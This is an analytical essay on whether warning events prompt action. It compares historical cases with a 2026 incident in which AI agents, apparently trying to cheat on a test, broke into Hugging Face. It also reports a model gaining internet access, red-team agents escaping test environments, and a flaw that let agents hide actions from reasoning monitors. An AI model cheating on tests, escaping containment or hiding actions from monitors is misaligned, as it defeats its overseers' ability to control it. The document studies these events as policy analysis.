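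Rivals' restraint would be harder to explain in these terms if a developer stopped for many months while a close competitor continued, or stopped because of a danger seen so far only in someone else's systems. Amodei has urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. The pauses at Anthropic don't clearly show whether companies will do so, because its own models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

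## Whether a warning event leads to action

Many people who doubt that developers will agree to slow down hope that a limited disaster will change the developers' minds. A warning event, which writers on AI often call a warning shot, is a limited accident or near miss that reveals a larger danger. It may teach little to experts who already understood the danger, but it could lead officials and companies to act on conclusions they had been ignoring.

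### Policy windows and focusing events

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon studied why the US government takes up some problems and leaves others alone for years. He concluded that three conditions must hold at the same time. Officials must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable solution ready, and politics must favour action, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new party has taken office. Kingdon called the short period when all three hold a policy window. Somebody also has to use the window, often a person who has promoted the same solution for years and now presents it as the answer to the current problem.

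A disaster mainly affects the first condition. Suppose that in an ordinary year there is a 10 percent chance that officials recognise a danger, a 50 percent chance that a solution is ready and a 20 percent chance that politics favour it. If these are independent, the chance of a new law is 1 percent. A disaster that raises recognition to 90 percent raises the chance of a law to 9 percent. That is a ninefold increase, but the law still fails about ten times in eleven. Having a solution ready for certain would double the chance to 18 percent. (The numbers are invented, and a bad enough disaster would change the politics too.)

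Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, looked more closely at the disasters. He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He found that such events affect policy more when an organised group is ready to use them. After American earthquakes, engineers and seismologists pressed for safer buildings. Few such advocates pressed for protection against hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

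Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law has passed than before. A historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood behind a successful law, and political will is hard to measure except by whether politicians acted. The account is more useful, though, soon after a disaster, when people can ask which of the three conditions is still missing.

### How governments came to limit CFCs

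People who hope for a useful warning event often cite the ozone layer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, and because the reactions don't use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any such loss of ozone.

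The United States acted anyway. Shoppers began to avoid spray cans, some manufacturers switched to other propellants, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans. This was fairly easy because propane, butane and hand pumps were cheap substitutes. The ban did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, where replacements were harder to find. World production of CFCs dipped, then grew again in the 1980s. Official estimates of the expected ozone loss and political interest in the problem both fell in those years.

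In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station was falling steeply each spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as suspect. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production and use by the end of the century.

Governments had already decided to negotiate a protocol on CFCs when the British paper reported the ozone hole. They had signed a framework agreement in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the paper. Scientists didn't yet know what caused the hole, so the negotiators largely kept it out of their arguments. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later described the treaty as preventive action based on the older theory. The hole surely made politicians and voters more worried, but its clearest effect came after the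 treaty was signed. By early 1988 aircraft measurements had tied the hole to chlorine, and a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, then announced that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production rather than halve it.

Industry's interests had shifted before the treaty. American CFC producers had lost their spray-can business while European competitors kept most of theirs, so the Americans preferred an international limit to another American ban. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply them within about five years if rules created a market. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the expected treaty, although accounts of the case often treat them as already available. A small number of companies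 made most of the world's CFCs, which also helped because it made production easy to count.

The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than a trillion dollars, even if no other country joined. The agency favoured controls and counted skin cancers far into the future, so it may have overstated the benefits, but they would have to be dozens of times smaller to fall below the cost.

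Comparing 1978 with 1987 gives some idea of how much each factor mattered. In 1978 the evidence was theoretical, but substitutes were cheap and one country's decision was enough. Limits on the other uses took nine more years and came only when producers expected to sell replacements. Better evidence helped most at the end, when it led to a complete cut instead of a partial one.

### Covid-19 and gain-of-function research

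Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that warning events would probably change little for AI. Early in the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, he had told colleagues to treat biological risk as a practice run for AI risk. His test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more infectious or deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve.

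Soares thought this should have been an easy case. Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Few scientists do the riskiest experiments, and governments could stop most of the work by no longer funding it. Yet there was nothing close to a global ban, and American agencies were still funding research that he considered dangerous. Advanced AI has far more money behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract, so he saw little reason to expect governments to do better with AI.

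Critics replied that a government that handles one problem badly can still handle another well. Programmers and officials dealt with the Y2K bug, the United States helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, and publicly funded astronomers track asteroids. Defenders of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these. Other critics thought he had given up too early, because campaigners for a major law often expect to spend six to ten years on it and to fail several times. Someone who had followed British pandemic policy thought it surprisingly easy to influence, but in the United States, Congress dropped a proposal for about $30 billion of pandemic preparedness.

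I find a different weakness more serious.

Nobody has established whether the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a laboratory or an animal. If it came from an animal, the pandemic was a warning about animal markets and disease surveillance more than about experiments. It is therefore unclear whether a government that did not ban gain-of-function research after the pandemic ignored its warning.

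An earlier warning had more effect on the policy. In 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments. It lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. These accidents were far smaller than the Covid-19 pandemic, but it was clear who had caused them.

American policy has changed again since Soares wrote. The White House issued stricter review rules in 2024. In May 2025, just before they were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Officials missed his 120-day deadline for writing one. A government did eventually act against the research, but more than five years after the pandemic began and under a president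 who blamed a Chinese laboratory for it. A later president can cancel the order, and it binds no other country, so the international coordination Soares had in mind is still missing.

### When disasters led to international agreements

Comparing several disasters gives a better idea of what helps than arguing about one:

| Event | Harm across borders | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Voluntary safety reviews, but no treaty |
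| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Worldwide | Binding limits on CFCs after 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Infections in many countries | Stronger international health rules in 2005 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid-19 | Worldwide | A binding agreement in 2025, without the United States or direct powers of enforcement |

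Governments reached agreements most readily when the harm crossed borders, its cause was clear, a trusted institution already existed, a solution was available and the main powers had reason to cooperate. After Chernobyl, they could turn to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members included the Soviet Union and Western countries and whose staff could draft treaties. During Covid-19, governments had the World Health Organization, but they quarrelled over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

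This list of conditions is plausible, but it comes from six famous cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so six cases are too few to show which conditions matter. The speed after Chernobyl is also less impressive than it looks, because the two conventions covered notifying other countries of an accident and providing help afterwards, but didn't require anyone to build safer reactors.

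A warning event can help even if it doesn't produce an agreement. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share the results. Operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. A small warning event may therefore be most useful as a chance to build an institution that people can expand after a larger one.

AI has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency, and people may struggle to establish whether a model, its developer or a malicious user caused a particular disaster. Soares's critics suggested that AI companies might change course after a warning event even if governments did not. A prediction market at the time gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

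### Reactions to the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach, which followed weeks of signals inside OpenAI, fits Birkland's description well. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse was possible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers considered it the first real case of a long-feared loss of control. The immediate consequences were limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done far more damage. The cause was also unusually clear, because OpenAI announced that it had traced the attack to its own agents.

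People disagreed about what it showed. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have, and that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take control of anything. He still thinks it should be a wake-up call. OpenAI's later experiments support part of his caution, since the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a company that wants to know what a model can do has to test it with fewer restrictions, so the danger during testing is real.

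*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the breach was new, and asks why this event had an effect when others did not. In the first days, it was not obvious that the breach would have one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that a week after the disclosure, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, one of those involved in the attack.

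OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The difference matters for policy because better security would solve the first problem but only partly solve the second.

### What OpenAI changed

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also conceded that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. This is stronger than the "could have" in the technical report, so Reuters' version matched the company's own words.

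The quickest changes used tools that OpenAI already had. Before the breach, it was running monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but not on the tests involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the propellants that replaced CFCs in spray cans, these measures were available and a fairly small sacrifice compared with giving up the product.

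Other measures were unfinished. OpenAI was still introducing more isolated test environments and building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Its eventual goal was automatic shutdown for severe problems.

OpenAI gave up more by pausing training in August, but the breach was not the only possible reason for the pause. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards to the breach and, separately, to the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It might have paused because of Astra's capabilities alone, though perhaps later or for less time.

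On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The August measures had evidently left gaps, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired these faults, and training resumed on 1 October.

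The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access during the renewed training and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every fault affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

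OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a changed attitude than an 11-day pause. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the company gave up a planned product because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The breach may have made those tests stricter or the executives more cautious, but the published reports don't show what OpenAI would have done with the same results in June.

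These decisions suggest that 7 percent was too low a forecast of the chance that an event could make AI developers take the risk more seriously, but they don't show that a warning event can make developers accept a long delay. Monitoring and isolation make a company's work safer without stopping it. DuPont could expect to sell a replacement for CFCs, but nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model, so a company that stops improving its models has nothing comparable to sell.

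### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcement.

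One of the accord's aims, stopping models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, closely matches what went wrong in July. But the accord also followed the September incident, Anthropic's disclosures about its own models and Amodei's call for a slower pace, so it can't be attributed to the July breach alone. By early December, most of the commitments had deadlines but had not yet been carried out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

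Some of the government's other activity began before the breach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced models before release. Baker Botts connects a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies with the recent breaches, but Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

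The main responses fall into these groups:

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Connection with the July breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Finished | Partly the breach, partly Astra and the September incident |
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | In force, according to the company | Direct, using existing tools |
| Automatic shutdown at OpenAI | Promised | Direct |
| Auditors and board committees | Promised, with dates | One of several causes |
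| Voluntary checks before release | Ordered in June | None, since the order came first |
| Trade commission investigation | Under way | Reportedly began before the disclosure |
| Federal law on advanced models | Proposals only | Earlier bills existed, and stronger ones followed |

### Congress after the midterm elections

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A day after that article, and only eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

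Democrats then won both houses in the elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many voters were worried about the electricity and water that data centres use, so that figure doesn't show how much the breach mattered. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but without a matching poll from before July, the result doesn't show that opinion changed.

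Proposals have become more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow, for which companies have no ready substitute.

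A law still needs votes that its supporters may not have. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

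Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The request is not legally binding, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January, so the companies have more reason to comply than they did in the summer.

It is too early to count the absence of a federal law as support for Soares. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and by early December less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. But AI developers may release several new models in the time Congress takes to pass one bill. Hashim and colleagues note that SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development, while most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, two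 years after the breach.

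## Procedures for turning warnings into action, and their record

Organisations can change their own procedures much faster than Congress can pass a law, and they nearly always change them after a disaster. They merge departments, appoint someone to argue the other side, set thresholds for action or let inspectors in. Most of these remedies are older than the AI industry, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

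### Betts's case against reorganisation

The political scientist Richard Betts thought that no reorganisation of intelligence agencies could prevent failure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), he argued that the worst mistakes come from leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and seldom from the people who collect or analyse information. A better-designed agency might deliver an estimate sooner, but leaders could still dismiss it.

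The proposals that followed the 1973 war illustrate his point. Reformers wanted Israel to have an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry, more independent civilian intelligence and a central unit to evaluate evidence. The United States already had, or had recently had, an equivalent of each. Yet *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) shows that two days before the attack, US agencies jointly judged that major hostilities remained "unlikely for the immediate future". Having the recommended offices didn't guarantee a warning, although the two failures weren't independent, because American analysts gave weight to Israeli views.

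Betts also thought that each popular remedy creates a new problem. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, summarises his objections:

| Remedy | New problem |
|---|---|
| Assume the worst about every threat | This is expensive, and no threat stands out if all of them are urgent. |
| Merge agencies | Competing analyses disappear, and the old rivalries tend to return. |
| Show leaders several opposing views | Leaders can pick the view that suits their existing policy. |
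| Appoint a devil's advocate | People discount objections that they know someone had to make. |
| Teach leaders about their own biases | Few leaders have the time or interest. |

Sometimes the remedy for one failure would have caused another. A rule to trust raw reports would have helped in 1973, when American officials disregarded signs of war because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. The same rule would have done harm in the Cyprus crisis a year later, when, according to a Senate committee, policymakers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to analysis.

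A leader who takes a warning seriously can lose influence if it proves false, making the next warning less effective. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger of an attack seriously in May 1973, and none came. A scholar of the war told Betts that Elazar complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. When he was right in October, he couldn't persuade his colleagues. This account is second-hand.

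The claim that failures are inevitable is a weak one, though, because hardly anyone thinks an intelligence service can avoid every surprise. Betts accepted that small reforms might reduce the number, and a reform that cut a country's surprises from ten in a century to seven would be well worth having. Betts also drew mostly on failures, although he himself thought that people notice one disaster and overlook many daily successes. A success can even look like a mistake. If an attacker learns that the other side is ready and calls off the attack, the analysts who predicted it seem to have been wrong.

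### What made some warnings usable

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tried to correct for this by comparing attacks that succeeded with attacks that officials prevented. He concluded that a usable warning needs both precise information about what the enemy is about to do and a decision-maker willing to listen. More imagination and better long-range analysis mattered less than most inquiries suggest.

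His military comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. In May 1942, American codebreakers believed that Japan's next target, which the Japanese called "AF" in their messages, was the island of Midway. Some officers in Washington doubted it. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to report by radio, without encryption, that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported in a message that AF was short of water. Admiral Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, sent his carriers to wait near the island, and they sank four Japanese carriers. The trick is a good model for anyone whose warning is doubted, since it took little effort and produced evidence that was hard to explain if the target lay elsewhere.

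Dahl set out his findings on terrorism in *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (Belfer Center, 2008). In February 1993, extremists bombed the World Trade Center in New York. A few months later the FBI arrested a group that was mixing fuel and fertiliser to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and two tunnels. The agencies that stopped this second plot had missed the first, and nobody had reorganised them in between. They had an informant, Emad Salem, inside the group, and after the bombing their superiors were more willing to listen. Salem had worked for the FBI in the same circle before the bombing, but the bureau had let him go in 1992.

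Because this comparison is within the same organisation, it counts against the idea that structure decides everything. But it also suggests that officials may need a disaster before they listen.

Dahl's other examples are less convincing. In one, a shop clerk told the authorities about a video of men firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI watched the men for 15 months before arresting them in May 2007 over an alleged plot to attack the Fort Dix army base. In another, the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had visited an al-Qaeda training camp. Dahl acknowledges that they were not planning any attack at the time, so it is doubtful that their arrest prevented one.

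The comparison also cannot measure how much precise information helps. Police can hardly arrest a group before an attack without knowing who its members are, so precise information will turn up in nearly every plot they foil. A researcher would need to include cases where officials had precise information and the attack went ahead anyway. Clumsy plotters are also easier to infiltrate, so good intelligence may be partly a sign of a weak opponent. Dahl concedes that none of the recently foiled plots involved al-Qaeda's "first team".

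According to Air University Press's review of Dahl's 2013 book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, military commanders and police officers use warnings differently. Commanders are used to moving forces on incomplete information, while police officers look for evidence that will stand up in court and may disregard other information. The reviewer wished Dahl had included terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, which might have separated the effect of who attacks from the effect of who receives the warning.

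Dahl and Betts disagree less than they seem to. Both doubt that reorganisation helps much, and both think that leaders reject good warnings. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts thought the main intelligence failure before September 11 was not collecting enough unambiguous information, which is close to Dahl's view. They differ over how much better information can achieve. Dahl thinks decision-makers will often act if the evidence is solid. START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement* gives his example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which heard before September 11 that terrorists might use hijacked airliners as bombs but was unconvinced without solid evidence.

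His advice is hard to apply to a strategic conclusion. A tip can reveal where a bomber lives, but no informant could have told the Air Force that its damage estimates left out fire. Someone who says a whole programme is heading the wrong way usually has to persuade others with an argument and some scattered facts.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

One way to get warnings heard is to make disagreement part of somebody's job. Three weeks after the 1973 war began, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote that the agencies' analysis had to include an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff sent a devil's advocate to a meeting of China analysts in January 1974 and then spent most of the year on a formal proposal.

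Marchio reports that the staff interviewed senior managers, who objected that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everybody knows the person is playing a role. One asked what policymakers should do, besides worry, about an alternative view that the agency had no grounds for accepting. Others said that many papers had to be ready too quickly for this. Some would accept the idea where a mistake would be especially harmful, which is sensible because the threshold for action is lowest there. According to the proposal, the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real effect. No formal system followed, although Marchio thinks the attempt helped prepare the way for a dissent group that the CIA created after September 11.

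The managers had an obvious interest in the outcome, because a devil's advocate would attack their papers. But experiments support their complaint about artificiality. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published a comparison of groups with a sincere dissenter and groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. It did better even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

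This is probably because a sincere dissenter takes a risk by disagreeing, which makes others wonder whether the dissenter is right. Someone carrying out an assignment risks nothing, and the group may feel that it has done its duty by listening. However, the experiments used small laboratory groups and measured what they thought of, not whether they made the right decision. The experiments also compared two kinds of dissent, whereas Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier laboratory studies compared a devil's advocate with an expert's recommendation alone and found that the devil's advocate helped people more. An assigned critic may therefore be a poor substitute for a sincere one but still better than none.

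Israel's experience is a longer but much less controlled test. The unit that Israeli Military Intelligence created after 1973 to argue against its own assessments avoided many of the weaknesses in the American proposal. According to a 2007 account by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, the unit's staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected, and their papers went straight to the head of intelligence and other senior decision-makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected.

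The unit still existed when Hamas attacked in 2023. Either leaders dismissed a strong argument from the unit that Hamas might invade, as Betts would expect, or the unit made no such argument because its staff shared the assumption they were there to question. Neither possibility shows that the unit was useless, because nobody has counted the errors it corrected over 50 years. But the unit may also have reassured commanders that somebody had already tested their beliefs.

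The army did have sincere dissenters in 2023, such as "V.", but they had no way to reach someone who could send troops. Since an organisation can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, it may do better to find the people who already do and let them put their case to a senior officer outside their own chain of command. This is easy with only two or three dissenters, but harder in a large organisation where hundreds of people are each worried about a different danger.

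### What the premortem study measured

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the whole team raises objections to a project before it starts. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed badly and to write down why. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can object without seeming disloyal.

To support the method, Klein wrote in a 2007 article that a 1989 experiment had found that imagining an event as having already happened made people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In that experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Placing the event in the past made little difference, but people gave longer explanations of events they took to be certain,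 with more reasons that described particular happenings. The researchers did not test whether those reasons would turn out to be correct, so the experiment could not show the improvement Klein described.

So the study supports telling a team that the project has definitely failed, instead of asking what might go wrong, but it doesn't show that the team will find the real dangers. Klein and two colleagues later tested the premortem on about 180 students who assessed a plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing arguments for and against. Lower confidence could be valuable, since people are often too confident in their plans, but it would be harmful if the plan were sound. A better test would record the dangers that teams list before many real projects and check later which ones occurred.

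A premortem takes about an hour, so it is worth trying even with little evidence that it works. Its weakness is that it only produces a list of possible failures. Someone then has to spend money to prevent them, and the team that listed them may not have the authority to do that.

### Cash before the Bangladesh floods

A tripwire deals with that last step. It is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that commits an actor to a stated response. The best-documented examples come from disaster relief. Relief agencies have traditionally waited for a flood or drought, assessed the damage and then appealed for money.

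In 2020 the United Nations tried a different approach along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. It had agreed beforehand on a plan, a source of money and two triggers:

1. Readiness: a forecast about ten days ahead gave a better than even chance of flooding of a severity expected once in five years. Agencies then checked their lists of recipients and prepared payments.
2. Action: the national forecasting centre, looking up to five days ahead, predicted that the river would rise well above its official danger level. The agencies then paid.

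The river met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million to three agencies, which it called its fastest allocation ever. One of them, the World Food Programme, sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households, roughly $1.2 million in all. Most of the money arrived before the flood peaked.

In a 2021 working paper, the economists Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst found that households that received the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, adults and children in those households were eating better. They had also lost fewer assets and borrowed less on expensive terms.

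The economists compared recipients with similar households that had not received the transfer, but they did not assign the transfer at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed. For example, households that are easy to pay by phone may be better connected in other respects. The main comparison was also between early cash and no cash, and almost any poor family is better off with an extra $53. To isolate the value of acting early, researchers would need to give other households the same sum after the flood. Households that were paid slightly earlier seemed to do better, which is some evidence that timing matters, but the evidence that the payments helped is stronger.

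Using two triggers makes sense when forecasts are uncertain. Suppose payments cost 20 units and would prevent a loss of 40 if a flood came. If the ten-day forecast gives a 50 percent chance of a flood, paying at once has an expected net benefit of zero. The agencies could instead spend 1 unit preparing and wait for the five-day forecast. If that forecast predicts every real flood and gives a false alarm in another 10 percent of cases, they pay in 60 percent of cases and the expected net benefit is 7 units (0.5 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 − 1). Without the preparation, they might not have time to act on the better forecast.

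### Why the flood trigger held

The flood plan overcame several of the obstacles that kept people from acting on warnings in other cases. The money was already available, so no official had to give up part of a budget. The agencies had already agreed who would act and on what evidence. Once the forecast crossed the threshold, the payments would go ahead unless someone intervened to stop them. The kind of inertia that kept the Manhattan Project going after its original purpose had gone therefore worked in favour of the precaution.

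Other conditions helped, and some are hard to reproduce. The forecasters had no stake in whether the agencies paid. Nobody powerful lost anything when the money went out, and a false alarm would still have given cash to poor families. Rivers also flood often enough for forecasters to compare past predictions with what happened and choose a reasonable trigger. A government planning for a pandemic has much less experience, and a company worried about losing control of its AI systems has even less.

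The design is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do when its own trigger would stop a profitable project. Suppose a company promises to pause if a test shows a dangerous capability, but pausing would hurt it five times as much as the loss of trust from breaking the promise. Leaving aside any concern it has about the danger, the company does better to break the promise, or to rewrite it before the test, which is less embarrassing. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without adequate safeguards in February 2026, before any outsider could hold it to the promise. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had already said that the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

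A company can have a good reason to change a trigger. Early tests of AI models were crude, and a company that could never revise its triggers might stop for a harmless result and miss a dangerous one. But the same people judge whether the trigger is faulty and whether the company can bear the consequences of obeying it. They could keep the flexibility and reduce the temptation to misuse it by agreeing that any weaker trigger takes effect only after a delay of, say, six months, or by giving an outside body a veto. A delay would also give employees and regulators time to object.

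### Triggers that wait for harm

Governments can set tripwires that a company can't rewrite, but these may still be triggered too late. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the conditions under which AI developers have to report incidents. Most of the conditions in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a powerful model's files would count as a critical safety incident only if it led to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief would have had the model for some time, and the developer might never learn what had happened to it.

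World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox or of human infection with a new influenza virus. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for when a model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, a model is stolen, or a developer loses control of a model. They found only one such trigger in SB 53, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a trigger that required injury would not have helped in the weeks beforehand.

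Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. In one of those three, a credible sign of danger had not been passed on, which is the kind of failure an early trigger should reveal. Excluding a local failure may be correct, because the framework is only meant for deciding whether other countries need to respond. But the researchers tested only known incidents. They didn't apply the criteria to a few hundred ordinary weeks at an AI company to measure how often they would raise false alarms.

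Gomez and colleagues also point out that many harms have no moment at which a trigger could fire. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trigger set to "any harm" would always be on. They recommend watching for an unusual change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. This requires companies to count harms in the same way, but they currently use different categories.

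### Outside checks on AI developers

An outsider with access to a company might notice a danger before it causes harm, and doesn't depend on the company for a career. The main arrangements for AI developers were all new at the end of 2026:

| Check | Position in early December 2026 | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| California's protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | How widely courts will read it |
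| EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act | In force since August 2026 | Whether AI staff will use it |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, under way at Anthropic and pledged by OpenAI | Whether a company will act on an unwelcome finding |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary, with companies due to hire them by 31 December | How independent they will be |
| Illinois's audit law | Passed, but without a record of audits to judge it by | Whether audits find serious faults, and what follows |
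| New York's RAISE Act, which requires incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 | How it works in practice |

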